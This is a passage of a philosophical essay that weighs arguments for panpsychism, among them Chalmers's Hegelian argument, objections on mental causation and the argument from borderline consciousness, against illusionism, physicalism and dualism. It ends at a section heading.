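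By contrast, the British philosopher Henry Taylor argues in *Is Panpsychism Simple?* that simplicity and parsimony give us good reason to reject panpsychism. Barry Dainton has also published a reply to Goff.

The argument has some force against someone who believes that matter has an experiential inner nature in brains and a completely different one everywhere else, because that person must explain the difference. But panprotopsychists believe that matter has one kind of non-experiential inner nature everywhere, which is just as uniform a picture as the panpsychist's. Goff can't rule this out by appealing to what we know about brains, because he grants that introspection reveals nothing about their parts. To get from a conscious brain to conscious particles, he needs the premise that only experience could make up experience, which takes us back to Strawson's argument. Simplicity can also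 mean several things. Panpsychists posit few kinds of property but an enormous number of conscious subjects, and they probably also need principles for when small experiences make up a larger one.

Eddington was more careful than his modern followers. He expected the background of other pointer readings to be "continuous with" what he found in his own case, but he didn't assume it always had the more specialised attributes of consciousness. That view fits panprotopsychism at least as well as panpsychism.

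Goff also argues that his opponents have no definite alternative, so the choice may be between experience and "we know not what". Pereboom has looked for physical candidates in the history of philosophy. One is solidity as Locke understood it, the property that explains why two bodies can't occupy the same place. But Mary could apparently learn all about solidity in her black and white room and still not know what it is like to see red. So even if such properties are inner natures, they don't seem to help explain consciousness. Coleman suggests instead that matter has qualities like those we meet in seeing colour, but that nobody experiences them until they play the right part in a mind.

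### Chalmers's Hegelian argument

The most systematic case for Russellian panpsychism is what Chalmers calls the Hegelian argument. The name refers to the pattern of thesis, antithesis and synthesis that people associate with Hegel, although Chalmers notes that it apparently comes from Fichte and that Hegel thought it simplistic. The thesis is physicalism, and the causal argument supports it:

1. Experiences make a difference to physical events.
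2. Every physical event that has a cause has a full causal explanation in physical terms.
3. If every such event has a full physical explanation, then anything that makes a difference to physical events must itself be grounded in the physical.

It follows that experience is grounded in the physical. The third premise is meant to rule out every movement we make having two independent causes, each sufficient by itself. It doesn't rule out explaining a collision both by a billiard ball and by the particles in the ball, because the ball consists of those particles and so isn't an independent cause.

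The antithesis is dualism, which the zombie argument supports. Taken at face value, the two arguments contradict each other. Chalmers thinks the word "physical" has two senses. In the narrow sense, physical properties are the roles that physicists describe, such as resisting acceleration. In the broad sense, they also include the inner natures that play those roles.

When we imagine a zombie, we copy a person's structure and behaviour. We can't deliberately copy the inner natures of the person's particles, because we don't know what they are. So we conceive of a structural zombie, a being with the same physical structure as a person but no experience. We have little reason to think we can conceive of a being that also shares all the person's inner natures and still lacks experience. The zombie argument therefore shows at most that *narrowly* physical facts don't ground experience. Mary's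 lessons also covered only structure, so we should expect them to have left something out.

In the causal argument, if roles need something to play them, then a causal explanation that mentions only roles is incomplete, and a full one includes the inner natures. The second premise is then true only in the broad sense of "physical", so the argument shows that experience is grounded in the *broadly* physical. The conclusions of the two arguments are consistent, and Russellian monists accept both. They believe that experience is grounded in the broadly physical but not in the narrowly physical. Chalmers says that whether to call this view physicalism is largely a question of words.

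This removes the contradiction, but many people who accept causal closure mean it in the narrow sense, that the facts physicists describe are enough to explain every movement. Chalmers suggests that a Russellian could grant them this and reject the third premise instead. Even if the roles are enough to explain every movement, the inner natures ground that explanation, so the two don't compete.

### Why our experience must consist of microexperience

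The synthesis works for only one version of panpsychism. Microexperiences have to be the inner natures that play the roles of mass and charge, because otherwise they would exist alongside the physical properties without causing anything. They also have to constitute our experience, so that our pains can affect the body through the microexperiences they consist of, as a billiard ball affects things through its particles.

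Emergent panpsychists hold instead that microexperiences merely cause ours. On this view, microexperiences may still have effects inside the particles, but the pain a person feels is something extra, and it faces the same problem with causal closure as it does in dualism. Chalmers also wants an ideal reasoner to be able to deduce the link between small and large experiences. If the link were necessary but inexplicable, panpsychists would have the same kind of unexplained connection that they object to in physicalism.

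Not all panpsychists accept this condition. In *Against Constitutive Russellian Monism*, Goff calls Russellian monism a beautiful theory of matter but argues against the constitutive form that Chalmers prefers. Anyone who agrees with Goff must either give up the main advantage the Hegelian argument is supposed to have over dualism or find another way to secure it.

Constitutive panprotopsychism passes the same test. Strawson and Goff have objected that Mary could learn all the facts about protoconscious properties in her room as easily as she learned the structural facts, and still not know what red is like. Torin Alter has replied that Mary could learn every structural fact in her room because the colourless language of science can fully express such facts, but perhaps no such language can fully express facts about inner natures. Amy Kind is more sceptical, arguing that panpsychism and panprotopsychism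 disagree about whether consciousness is fundamental, so a theory that covers both hasn't settled the central question.

### Does the inner nature do any work?

The most contested part of the argument is its claim to give experience a causal role. In *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*, Howell (2014) accepts for the sake of argument that experiences are the inner natures of physical powers, but denies that they have their effects because of how they feel. A red brick can break a window, but not because it is red. Howell thinks the feel of an experience may be similarly irrelevant to its effects.

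Howell supports this by comparing three possible worlds, using red and green as stand-ins for whatever particles might feel. In the first world, an experience of red plays the role of negative charge. In the second, green plays that role and red plays a role connected with spin, so red feels the same in both worlds but has different effects. In the third, red and green both play the charge role, so two different feels have the same effects. Howell concludes that every inner nature has two separable aspects, its feel and whatever is responsible for its causal powers. The second aspect is enough to produce every physical event, so the feel contributes nothing of its own.

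A panpsychist might answer that the experience has no second aspect, and that a law of nature gives it the power to repel. Howell replies that this undermines the reason for believing in inner natures. Russellians insisted that an electron can't just have a power, any more than a glass can just be fragile, and that something about the electron must explain its power. If they now allow that an experience has a power that nothing about the experience explains, they could just as well have allowed the same of the electron.

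Alter and Coleman (2019), in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, ask in what sense Howell's worlds are possible. If he means that they could exist under different laws of nature, their possibility shows little about causes in our world. One event can cause another under our laws even if it wouldn't under other laws, and most philosophers who think the laws could have been different don't conclude that nothing causes anything. If he means that the worlds are possible under our laws, his conclusion would be reasonable, because our laws would then hold whichever experience was present. But Russellian monists should deny that the worlds are possible in this sense. On their view, it is a law of nature that this particular experience plays the charge role, so a world in which another experience plays it has different laws.

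This is a good answer to the argument from possible worlds. Without it, Howell's reasoning would threaten any categorical property, experiential or not, whose powers depend on laws that might have been different. It doesn't fully answer his complaint about motivation. Panpsychists can say that a law must relate things that have some nature or other, but this is a weaker demand than the one they made of the glass, and a structuralist will feel less pressure to accept it. Coleman and Alter (2018) are also careful in describing the benefit, writing in *Panpsychism and Russellian Monism* that the view gives consciousness a crucial role "in (or closely related to)" physical causation. In their later paper they argue that if someone insists on a stricter sense of causing, consciousness is still integrated enough because it underlies the physical powers.

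Some panpsychists prefer to say that an experience guarantees certain effects by its nature, so the link between them couldn't have been otherwise. Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that we can observe this in ourselves, since the way pain feels makes us try to avoid it. Howell concedes that such a view might escape his argument. But he finds it an odd position for people who trusted the zombie argument, because experience without anything physical also seems conceivable. If they reply that this only seems possible, physicalists can say the same about zombies. Alter and Coleman think the objection misunderstands what Russellian monists have to accept. Mørch's example is persuasive for pain, but it is much harder to imagine a feeling that by its nature would make one electron repel another with exactly the force physicists measure.

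The argument so far concerns the experiences of particles, but the original question was whether your pain moves your hand. William Robinson has argued that even if inner natures have physical effects, our consciousness doesn't inherit them. Defenders of Russellian monism reply that this is a general puzzle about how large things can be causes when their parts already produce all the effects, and that nobody takes it to show that billiard balls cause nothing. But we understand how particles make up a billiard ball, and nobody has yet explained how the experiences of particles make up a pain. Until someone does, panpsychists can claim at most to have found a causal role for the experience of an electron.

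## The argument that no line can be drawn between conscious and unconscious things

Panpsychists have another argument, which doesn't depend on any view about the inner nature of matter. A fertilised egg grows into a baby, and single-celled organisms evolved into people, by steps so small that no single one looks important. If experience can't come on gradually, it either switched on at one of those steps or was there all along. The argument has four premises:

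1. At any moment a thing either has experience or has none. There are no borderline cases.
2. A series of tiny steps connects things that clearly have experience, such as people, with things that seem to have none.
3. If experience exists at only one end of the series, then, given the first premise, one exact step separates the things that have it from the things that don't.
4. It is unbelievable that so tiny a step should make that difference.

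It follows that both ends have experience, or that neither does, which few people accept.

Suppose a woman has a toothache, and a very powerful being changes her brain one particle at a time until only a lump of salt remains. Each step is smaller than the changes that warmth alone makes in a brain from moment to moment. At the start she feels pain. If the lump of salt feels nothing, then somewhere in the series a stage with experience is followed by a stage without it, and the two differ by a single particle.

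Baldness doesn't need a sharp boundary. A man who loses his hairs one by one is for a long time neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and no single hair makes the difference. The first premise rules out such borderline cases for experience.

### From Clifford to Goff

The argument began with evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the English mathematician William Clifford, who wrote in 1874 that nobody could point to the place in our line of descent where consciousness came in. He couldn't believe in "so enormous a jump" from one creature to the next, and concluded that even an amoeba has something "of the same nature with our own consciousness". In 1890 William James urged his readers to try every way of thinking about consciousness that didn't make it burst into the universe as "a new nature".

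But nobody can point to the first mammal either, even though there were once no mammals. Mammals evolved gradually, through animals that were like mammals in some ways and not in others. Clifford's argument therefore needs a further reason to think that experience, unlike mammals, can't have emerged gradually.

Goff (2013), in *Orthodox property dualism + linguistic theory of vagueness = panpsychism*, argues that property dualists cannot draw a line between conscious and unconscious things. These dualists accept the arguments from zombies and Mary, and think that experience is a non-physical property that brains have under basic laws of nature. Goff also assumes a popular theory that vagueness belongs to words, not the world. "Tall" might mean at least six feet, or at least six feet and one inch. John has an exact height, and if it is unclear whether he is tall, that is because nobody has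 chosen between the exact meanings the word could have.

If "conscious" is vague in this way, it too must have several possible exact meanings. Goff argues that a property dualist should be able to find them just by thinking. The zombie argument works only if we can tell from our concept of consciousness what consciousness is. Otherwise physicalists can give their usual reply that zombies only seem possible because of how our concepts work. Yet we can't find more exact meanings of "has an inner life of some kind". An inner life can be rich or poor, but it seems that a thing must either have one or not. The only candidates are definitions in terms of abilities and behaviour, which anyone who accepts the zombie argument has already rejected.

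The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that knowing what something is requires knowing how to classify its borderline cases. In *Borderline consciousness* (2023), he points out that someone could know that gold is the element with 79 protons in its nucleus without knowing what to say about an atom with one of those protons held partway out of the nucleus.

If Goff is right, though, property dualists can't plausibly draw a line between conscious and unconscious things. He imagines God turning Lot's wife into a pillar of salt one particle at a time. If she was conscious and the pillar isn't, the basic laws connecting matter with experience must be exact down to the last particle. Goff compares this with finding that a blue balloon turns pink only if it is 42% one kind of elastic, 38% another and 20% a third, with a certain thickness and diameter, exact to a billionth of a millimetre.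 We would never accept this as a basic law, and would look for something more general behind it. Goff finds a basic law about exact arrangements of particles in a brain far less believable than that, so he tells property dualists to "embrace conscious pillars of salt". He adds that scientists don't reject theories for contradicting what the average person thinks.

The argument leads to a different panpsychism from the one most panpsychists defend. It implies that tables are conscious, and so is every other large collection of particles, including one made up of your left foot and the Moon, but it doesn't show that a single electron is conscious. Goff allows that a basic law might require at least four particles for consciousness, because a small whole number isn't arbitrary in the way that an exact arrangement of billions is. Strawson and Coleman hold nearly the reverse, that fundamental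 things have experience but tables and rocks, as wholes, don't.

The argument counts against panpsychism. If a brain has a mind of its own and a rock contains only the separate experiences of its particles, then a brain that gradually turned into a rock would have to lose its mind at some point. Schwitzgebel notes that panpsychists can avoid drawing a line only by granting experience to every possible combination of particles. Each particle in your body would then belong to something like 10^(10^79) conscious things. Robinson, in *A Wake Up Call*, his reply to Goff, denies that property dualists must accept the conclusion but agrees that they must face the challenge.

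### Can experience be borderline?

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, and it is hard to find a clear counterexample. Drowsiness isn't one because, as the blog post *The Negative Semantic Argument* says, there is definitely something it is like to be only partly awake. The philosopher Michael Tye once used the example of a tone that fades until you can't tell whether you hear it. He now thinks that someone who no longer hears the tone hears silence, which is also an experience.

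Simon (2017) argues in *Vagueness and Zombies* that "conscious" has no borderline cases. He holds that any borderline case of any word can be described in a way that would show a competent speaker why it is borderline. For "bald" we could describe how much hair the man has left, but for "conscious" we would presumably have to describe the creature's brain and behaviour. If zombies are conceivable, a competent speaker could accept that whole description and still suppose that the creature definitely feels nothing. No such description would then show that the creature is a borderline case, so Simon concludes that there are none. He needs only the claim that zombies are conceivable, which many physicalists grant, so his argument applies to more people than Goff's does.

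Schwitzgebel thinks we shouldn't expect to have a description of a borderline conscious state, at least not yet. We try to picture such a state by imagining what it would be like to be in it. But a borderline state isn't definitely like anything, so the attempt must fail whether or not such states exist. He compares it to looking for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only men who are definitely bald. David Papineau, a British physicalist, similarly suggests that if we imagine an experience from the inside by putting ourselves into a state like it, then imagining a borderline experience would itself be only borderline conscious.

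Our concept of consciousness may also be a poor guide to whether consciousness has borderline cases. Schwitzgebel says people in 1500 might have believed that metals shade gradually from lead into gold and that everything is definitely either alive or not. They would have been wrong on both points, even though they were talking about real gold and real living things. Biologists now count viruses as borderline cases of life. Tye rejects the comparison with life because he thinks that if our concept of consciousness changed as our concept of life did, we would have to conclude that experience had never existed, which is absurd. Papineau replies that we might only have to give up the idea that experience involves some extra non-physical ingredient.

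These replies show that our failure to imagine a borderline case is weak evidence that none exist. Schwitzgebel believes there are borderline cases because nearly everything scientists have proposed as the basis of consciousness comes in degrees. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available for processes such as speech, planning and memory. But information can be shared more or less widely, and for longer or shorter periods. A snail's nervous system also coordinates its whole body, and there is no obvious amount of sharing at which consciousness should definitely start.

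This is a good reason for people who believe that consciousness consists in such a process. Schwitzgebel openly assumes "mainstream naturalism", which dualists and panpsychists don't. So the first premise is plausible to people who already think experience is something more than what the brain does, and much less plausible to everyone else.

### Tye's change of mind

Tye is the most striking convert, because for decades he was a leading physicalist about consciousness who argued that what an experience is like depends entirely on what it represents. His book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021) starts from a paradox. If physicalism is true, consciousness is vague, because every physical process that might be consciousness has vague boundaries. Yet Tye is convinced that consciousness is sharp. According to *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness*, a Closer To Truth summary that he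 has checked, he thinks we know this by reflection alone, as we know that a surface can't be red and green all over. He also finds it incredible that something sharp and new simply appeared during evolution.

Tye's solution divides consciousness into two elements. The first, consciousness*, is a basic, sharp property that has no content and belongs to fundamental particles. The second, representation, is vague. When particles form a state that represents something and plays the right part in a global workspace, their consciousness* passes to the whole state, which is then conscious in the ordinary sense. Seeing red, for example, is a conscious* state that represents red. Rocks have no such states, so they aren't conscious. Tye compares this with a group of graceful dancers, which may or may not be graceful as a group.

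Tye doesn't conclude that particles have miniature versions of our experiences. *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel 2021) quotes him as writing that quarks "are conscious* but not conscious". Tye calls this panpsychism, for instance in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism* (2023), but many philosophers would call it panprotopsychism. It is unclear which label fits. In *Michael Tye, Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2023), Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget take him to mean that there is something it is like to be a particle, though nothing in particular.

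Tye accepts that experience can be vague in some ways. A state can be on the border between pain and pressure, for example. But he denies that you can be on the border between feeling something and feeling nothing.

It isn't clear that Tye has escaped the paradox. Reviewing *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Papineau objects that it is vague whether a state plays the right part in the workspace, as Tye admits. Some borderline states would then receive consciousness* and others almost exactly like them wouldn't, which is the arbitrariness Tye complained of in physicalism. Mendelovici and Bourget raise the same problem. Tye replies that a sharp property can play a vague role. That is true, but it doesn't settle which borderline states have the property.

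In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, P. D. Magnus described another series of tiny steps. Suppose that some particles lack consciousness*, and that someone replaces the electrons in your body with electrons of this kind. Replacing one or two surely wouldn't matter, but would replacing 10^23? Schwitzgebel could think of answers, such as that a single conscious* particle is enough, but he found them ad hoc.

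### Would a sharp threshold be absurd?

Even Tye seems to need a threshold, so it matters whether a sharp one is as hard to believe as the argument assumes. Many changes in nature are sudden. Water cools steadily and then freezes, and a wooden beam bends a little more with each added kilogram until it snaps. Schwitzgebel replies that neither change is perfectly sharp. The water is partly frozen for a time, and only quantum jumps, such as an electron's move from one energy level to another, have no intermediate stage.

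Freezing also changes many properties together, so you can suddenly cut the water into blocks or rest a coin on it. If consciousness switched on like this, we would expect memory, attention and behaviour to change at the same moment. But people going under anaesthetic can pass through intermediate states in which different brain networks change at different times, and the abilities of different animals form close to a continuum. If little else changes when consciousness switches on, it seems to make little difference to what we do.

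A defender of thresholds can answer that experience begins with a tiny amount, just as someone with one cent definitely has money, though a negligible sum. Schwitzgebel asks which animal would have so little experience. Lizards have complex vision, so if they have any experience they presumably have a good deal, and much the same goes for ants and snails. He thinks anyone looking for the smallest possible experience should look in the simplest possible systems, which leads back towards panpsychism.

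His objections are strongest against a threshold in some familiar brain process and weaker against a basic law, because a simple law can produce an exact cut-off. Ignoring air resistance and everything except the Earth, a rocket that leaves the ground at slightly less than about 11.2 kilometres per second will eventually fall back, and one that leaves slightly faster never will. The exact speed depends on every particle in the Earth, but a short formula gives it without listing them. Experience might likewise begin when some quantity in a brain passes a certain value. If so, Goff's balloon is a poor comparison, because the law he imagines is a list of unrelated numbers. But nobody has found such a quantity, and the threshold might still look arbitrary.

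Physicalists could choose an exact threshold too. Mendelovici and Bourget suggest, as an illustration, identifying consciousness with neural oscillations between 39.12409825 and 40.185282624 hertz. Physicalism allows this, so physicalists don't have to say that consciousness is vague. But they would have to explain why a brain oscillating slightly outside that range feels nothing.

The least arbitrary threshold is zero, meaning any amount of the relevant quantity is enough for consciousness. Tye uses this against integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how far a system's parts work as a single whole. He argues that if any amount of integrated information is enough, then thermometers are conscious, and if it takes some larger amount, consciousness becomes vague.

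### A cheaper panpsychism

Physicalists face a similar choice if they take their theories literally. In the online essay *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism*, St Jules (2020) examined how simple a system could be and still have the features that various theorists consider necessary for consciousness. Some neuroscientists emphasise recurrent processing, in which signals travel back to the cells that influenced them. Two neurons connected to each other are enough for that, and an electron does something similar when it pushes on its neighbours and they push back. On some higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious if another state monitors it and predicts what it will do. But almost any effect gives some information about what its cause will do next, so this too happens everywhere to a slight degree.

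We could require a conscious system to have a minimum number of neurons or level of accuracy, but St Jules thinks any such threshold would be arbitrary. The essay concludes that these theories don't rule out panpsychism, not that panpsychism is true. In a note added in 2022, St Jules conceded that the essay had stretched some of the theories. Global workspace theory, for instance, is better understood as a description of what accompanies consciousness in human brains than as a test for consciousness in any system.

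Another, simpler reply compares "conscious" to "tall". An ant has some height but isn't tall. If "conscious" works the same way, a pair of neurons can have a little of what matters and still not be conscious, even though nobody can say exactly how much is enough. People who insist that consciousness has no borderline cases can't use this reply.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about ethics and consciousness, accepts that everything is conscious to some degree, but he uses "consciousness" for a cluster of features such as memory, self-monitoring and responding to the world. Everything resembles typical conscious things at least slightly, so everything is at least slightly conscious. The same reasoning applies to almost any concept, and critics have parodied the view as "panhousism", on which everything is slightly a house. A defender can answer that a tree does keep off some rain, and gets closer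 to being a house when someone turns it into a log cabin. That seems right, but then the claim that an electron is slightly conscious means only that it has faint versions of a few features that brains have, which Dennett could have accepted.

Views like Tomasik's are what the blog essay *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism* calls naturalistic, and they are forms of physicalism. Tomasik holds that an electron's consciousness is nothing more than what the electron does, and that zombies are inconceivable. Goff and Strawson, by contrast, believe that experience is a real feature of matter that no description of behaviour could capture. Tomasik's view requires almost no assumptions beyond physicalism, but it offers no help to someone who thinks that physicalists have left experience out.

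Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, defended a position between the two in 2025. He assumes that there is something it is like to be each thing in the universe, and that what it is like depends on how the thing works. A rock has no senses, so nothing enters its point of view. It has no memory, so it has no sense of time, and it has no representation of itself. Its "phenomenology", Millidge's word for what it is like to be something, is therefore empty. He thinks nothing had much of an inner life until evolution produced brains, which bring information together, store it and use it to plan.

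Millidge accepts the idea of an empty point of view because he finds the alternative stranger. If some arrangements of matter had this quality and others very like them didn't, something almost mystical would have to pick out the ones that did. He compares his view with gravity, which acts between every pair of atoms, although the pull is nearly always too weak to matter. But even the weakest pull differs from no pull, and it is hard to say how a point of view with nothing in it differs from having none. If there is no difference, the first appearance of content in some early nervous system is a new beginning, which raises the question of whether it was sudden or gradual.

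Unlike Tomasik, Millidge treats the existence of first-person points of view as a fundamental fact, and he acknowledges that he is assuming the hard problem away. He also doesn't share the Russellian panpsychists' view that particles have an inner nature made of experience and that large minds consist of small ones, so he doesn't face the usual combination problem. The drawback is a kind of epiphenomenalism, because on his account what it is like to be something has no effects of its own.

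## Whether physicalism, dualism and illusionism are inconsistent

Every argument for panpsychism has a premise that supporters of some rival theory reject. That doesn't make the rivals inconsistent, because an inconsistent theory implies a contradiction, and people who reject a premise usually do so to avoid one. They may have to believe something very odd instead, but odd beliefs can be true. Most contemporary philosophers and theorists also take consciousness to be purely physical, according to Mørch (2023) in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, while a significant minority favour dualism, panpsychism or something else.

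Nagel's four premises together lead to panpsychism or something close to it, so they are a convenient way to compare the theories. The premises are that organisms consist only of matter (material composition), that their mental states are real (realism), that the properties of a whole derive from its parts (non-emergence), and that mental states are not physical properties and do not follow from them (non-reduction). The table shows which premises the supporters of each theory accept.

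| Theory | Material composition | Realism | Non-emergence | Non-reduction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusionism | Yes | No | Yes | Doesn't arise | Toothache turns out not to feel like anything |
| Physicalism that accepts experience | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody could deduce the experience from the brain state |
| Dualism with a soul | No | Yes, but experience belongs to the soul | Can accept | Yes | How the soul affects the body |
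| Emergence under basic laws | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Extra laws, and trouble with causal closure |
| Panprotopsychism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly anyone can say what the special properties are |
| Panpsychism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | How small experiences make up a large one |

### Illusionism

Illusionists believe that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. Dennett and the British philosopher Keith Frankish are the best known. Illusionists agree that people see traffic lights, wince, and complain of toothache, but deny that there is anything it is like to do so. In Frankish's version, we systematically misrepresent our own mental states as having a felt quality.

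Illusionists think we are mistaken when we judge that our pains feel like something. One objection is that an illusion is normally an experience, so it seems that somebody must be conscious to have it. When a straight stick in water looks bent, for example, there is something it is like to see it that way. In *The Nature of Subjective Experience* (2026), an interview with the writer Tony Sobrado, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin explains why this objection fails. Illusionists think the seeming is a false judgement that the brain produces, and a false judgement needn't be an experience. A man may be certain that he locked the front door when he didn't, without having any special sensation.

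Illusionists' best argument starts from what people say. When you bite into a lemon and remark on how sour it is, events in your brain control the nerves and muscles that move your tongue. If causal closure is true, scientists could in principle explain the remark completely in physical terms. They could explain in the same way why philosophers write books about the hard problem. Chalmers calls the task of explaining why we think there is a hard problem the meta-problem of consciousness. Suppose scientists solve it without ever mentioning a felt quality. Then we would have said and written the same things if there had been no such quality, and our conviction that there is one looks like poor evidence for it. McLaughlin, who isn't an illusionist, compares the resulting position to disbelief in ghosts. Someone who doesn't believe in ghosts doesn't need a theory of how ghosts fit into nature,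 though the reports of ghosts still need explaining.

The argument is strongest against dualists who accept causal closure, because on their own view experience plays no part in causing what they write about it. In a discussion below his blog post *Can Panpsychism be Tested and Does It Matter?*, Goff gives the panpsychist's answer that conscious states are the inner nature of the brain events that produce the words, so the physical explanation is already about them. A reader, David Nyman, objected that a computer program would give the same output on silicon chips as on circuits that use light. Since the program cannot detect which it is running on, nothing in its output could refer to the difference. If our words likewise depend only on what the parts of the brain do, Nyman asked, how could they be about what those parts are in themselves? Goff replied that he rejects this account of what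 makes a thought about something. He thinks that consciousness gives our thoughts their content. That reply is consistent, but an illusionist has no reason to accept it, and can still point out that the words would have been the same whatever the parts of the brain are in themselves.

The main panpsychist reply is that experience is the surest thing we know. In the post, Goff considers the rule that we should believe only in what we can observe, or what our observations support. Nobody can open a skull and observe a feeling, so anyone who follows this rule strictly has no reason to believe in consciousness. Goff calls Dennett "admirably consistent" for accepting this. But he thinks the rule is wrong, because each of us is more certain that our own consciousness exists than of anything we know by observation. A theory of the world therefore has to account for consciousness as well as for what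 instruments record. Strawson, writing in the London Review of Books, calls many self-described naturalists in philosophy "noturalists", since in his view they are extreme anti-naturalists.

Illusionists can answer that if their theory were true, we would feel just as certain as we do. So the certainty can't settle the matter by itself, and to a committed illusionist Goff's reply repeats the judgement in dispute. Illusionists can also point to cases where people are wrong about their own experience. Dennett points out that people think they see a whole scene in detail, although we see sharply only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. If you stare at a raised thumb in front of a page of text, even the words next to the nail are too blurred to read. But McLaughlin notes that we discover this mistake by attending more carefully to what seeing is like. The example shows that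 we can be wrong about the details of our experience, but it doesn't support the idea that we have no experience.

Goff is therefore right that illusionism is consistent but implausible. McLaughlin, himself a physicalist, says he has no reason at all to believe it and responds to it with an incredulous stare.

### Physicalists who accept experience

Most physicalists agree with Goff that a toothache feels like something, so they accept realism. They reject non-reduction, which combines two claims that they want to separate. The first is that nobody could deduce what an experience is like from the physical facts, and the second is that experiences are not physical properties. McLaughlin accepts the first and denies the second. The argument that allows physicalists to do this is called the phenomenal concept strategy.

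People with a rare condition called congenital insensitivity to pain never feel pain. Suppose that one of them becomes a neuroscientist and learns to recognise the brain state, N, that other people are in whenever they are in pain. She can think about N as well as any of her colleagues. When you stub your toe, you also think about a state you are in, but you pick it out by attending to how it feels. According to physicalists like McLaughlin, you and the neuroscientist are thinking about the same state. The argument then runs as follows:

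1. There is one property and there are two ways of thinking about it. The scientist's concept comes from a theory of the brain. Yours is a phenomenal concept, which people apply directly to their own experiences.
2. The two concepts work so differently in the mind that no amount of reasoning leads from one to the other. The scientist can't work out what pain is like, and you can't tell by paying attention to your toe that your pain is N.
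3. This is why we can imagine N without pain. Since nothing in either concept conflicts with the absence of the other, we find no contradiction.
4. But this is a fact about our concepts. If pain is N, then N can't occur without pain, because nothing can occur without itself. Zombies are therefore conceivable but impossible.

Papineau, who defends a version of the phenomenal concept strategy, thinks most contemporary materialists accept its central idea, that phenomenal concepts are a special kind of concept but refer to ordinary material properties.

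Physicalists still need a reason to think that pain *is* N. McLaughlin thinks that if neuroscientists found that people are in pain exactly when they are in N, the best explanation would be that pain and N are identical. He thinks it would then be a mistake to ask why N gives rise to pain, because nothing gives rise to itself.

If McLaughlin is right, Nagel's argument goes wrong early. Nagel thought that something about the brain must make pain happen, and that correlations are at best evidence of some deeper necessity. But if pain is identical with a brain state, the connection is necessary even though the brain state doesn't make pain happen. Kripke argued that if A is B, then A couldn't have failed to be B, because everything is necessarily identical with itself. Nagel also hoped that people would one day form new concepts, of properties neither mental nor physical, that would connect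 the brain with experience. McLaughlin doubts that such connecting properties exist, and on his view physicalists don't need them. In *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*, Nagel later agreed that the link between brain and mind must be necessary and only appears to be contingent, but he continued to reject attempts to close the gap by defining mental states in physical terms.

When we seem to imagine water without hydrogen, we are really imagining some other clear liquid that fills the lakes and looks like water. Kripke pointed out that we can't explain the apparent possibility of pain without N in the same way. Anything that feels exactly like pain is pain, so there is no lookalike to imagine instead. Physicalists therefore need a special account of phenomenal concepts and can't simply repeat what they say about water.

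Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that physicalists can't use a feature of our concepts to explain why we find a gap between brain and experience. Call the proposed feature C. Either we can conceive of our physical duplicates lacking C or we can't. If we can, then the physical facts leave C unexplained, and physicalists have replaced one gap with another. If we can't, then zombies, our physical duplicates without consciousness, also have C. But we know what pain feels like and zombies don't, so a feature that they share with us can't explain our situation.

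Papineau is willing to accept this dilemma. A physicalist can say that if we describe our knowledge of pain physically, a physical duplicate would share it. If we describe it in terms of feelings, nobody could deduce it from physics, but that is the original gap again, which physicalists always said would be there. This reply seems fair. It leaves physicalism consistent, though anyone who thought the original gap needed more than a story about concepts will still think so.

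Goff objects that if physicalists are right about our concepts of experience, your concept of pain tells you almost nothing about what pain is. He thinks that this is plainly false and that someone in pain knows what it is for a thing to be in pain. The objection has force, but panpsychists can use it only to a limited extent. Goff himself had argued against Strawson that full insight into our experiences would leave no room for tiny experiences within them. As a panpsychist, he needs introspection to reveal enough to show that pain isn't a brain state, without revealing so much that it rules out particles' experiences within ours.

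So physicalists who accept experience don't contradict themselves. Chalmers's objection to a link that nothing more basic explains still stands, and McLaughlin calls the challenges to his own view "truly formidable". He also admits that his view depends on neuroscientists finding exact correlations, which they haven't yet done.

### Dualism and emergence

Traditional dualists reject material composition because they think a person has a soul as well as a body. Many modern dualists, along with emergentists who aren't panpsychists, accept that we consist entirely of matter but reject non-emergence. They think that when matter forms something like a working brain, a basic law of nature ensures that experience occurs. The earlier doubt about such laws was that they would be unlike any that physicists know, but a law can be unusual without being contradictory.

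The more serious problem is how pain could move matter if it is fundamental. A hurricane moves atoms through the smaller things it is made of, so physicists can explain the atoms' motion without mentioning hurricanes. Fundamental pain would have no smaller physical parts to work through, so it would have to act on matter directly. McLaughlin argues that physicists would then have to add pain to their list of fundamental things to get a complete theory of motion, and he thinks they will never need to. Papineau adds that there is no sign in neuroscience or cell biology of a special causal power that comes with consciousness.

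A dualist might say that your pain and the events in your brain are each sufficient to make you wince, just as two bullets can each be sufficient to kill a man. But if one of the bullets had missed, the man would have died at a slightly different moment or in a slightly different way. If pain were a redundant cause of your wince, the wince would have been physically identical without it, so pain would make no difference to anything.

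So dualists must again choose between denying causal closure, which Chalmers describes as a large bet on the future of physics, and accepting epiphenomenalism, which requires them to explain why our reports of our feelings match those feelings so well. Huxley, the nineteenth-century biologist, was an epiphenomenalist, and so was Jackson when he devised the Mary thought experiment. McLaughlin finds the view absurd but grants that he can't refute it by reasoning alone.

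Unlike panpsychists, dualists also don't have to explain how a person's mind could consist of smaller minds, because they can treat each mind as fundamental, with its colours and pains already in it. The drawback is that the world then contains a great many more fundamental things. Chalmers regards dualism with souls and Russellian monism as the two serious contenders for anyone who has given up on standard physicalism. He divides his confidence about equally between them, so he presumably doesn't think this kind of dualism is contradictory.

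Emergence may be closer to the panpsychist family of views than it looks. The philosopher Joseph Levine (2017), reviewing the collection *Panpsychism: Contemporary Perspectives*, says he long believed in a basic law connecting brains with experience. He has begun to wonder whether that law could be restated as one about particles. Each particle would have a property that makes it contribute to experience when it is part of a system like a brain. If so, he writes, he counts "almost automatically" as a panprotopsychist, and he doesn't mind.

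### Panprotopsychism

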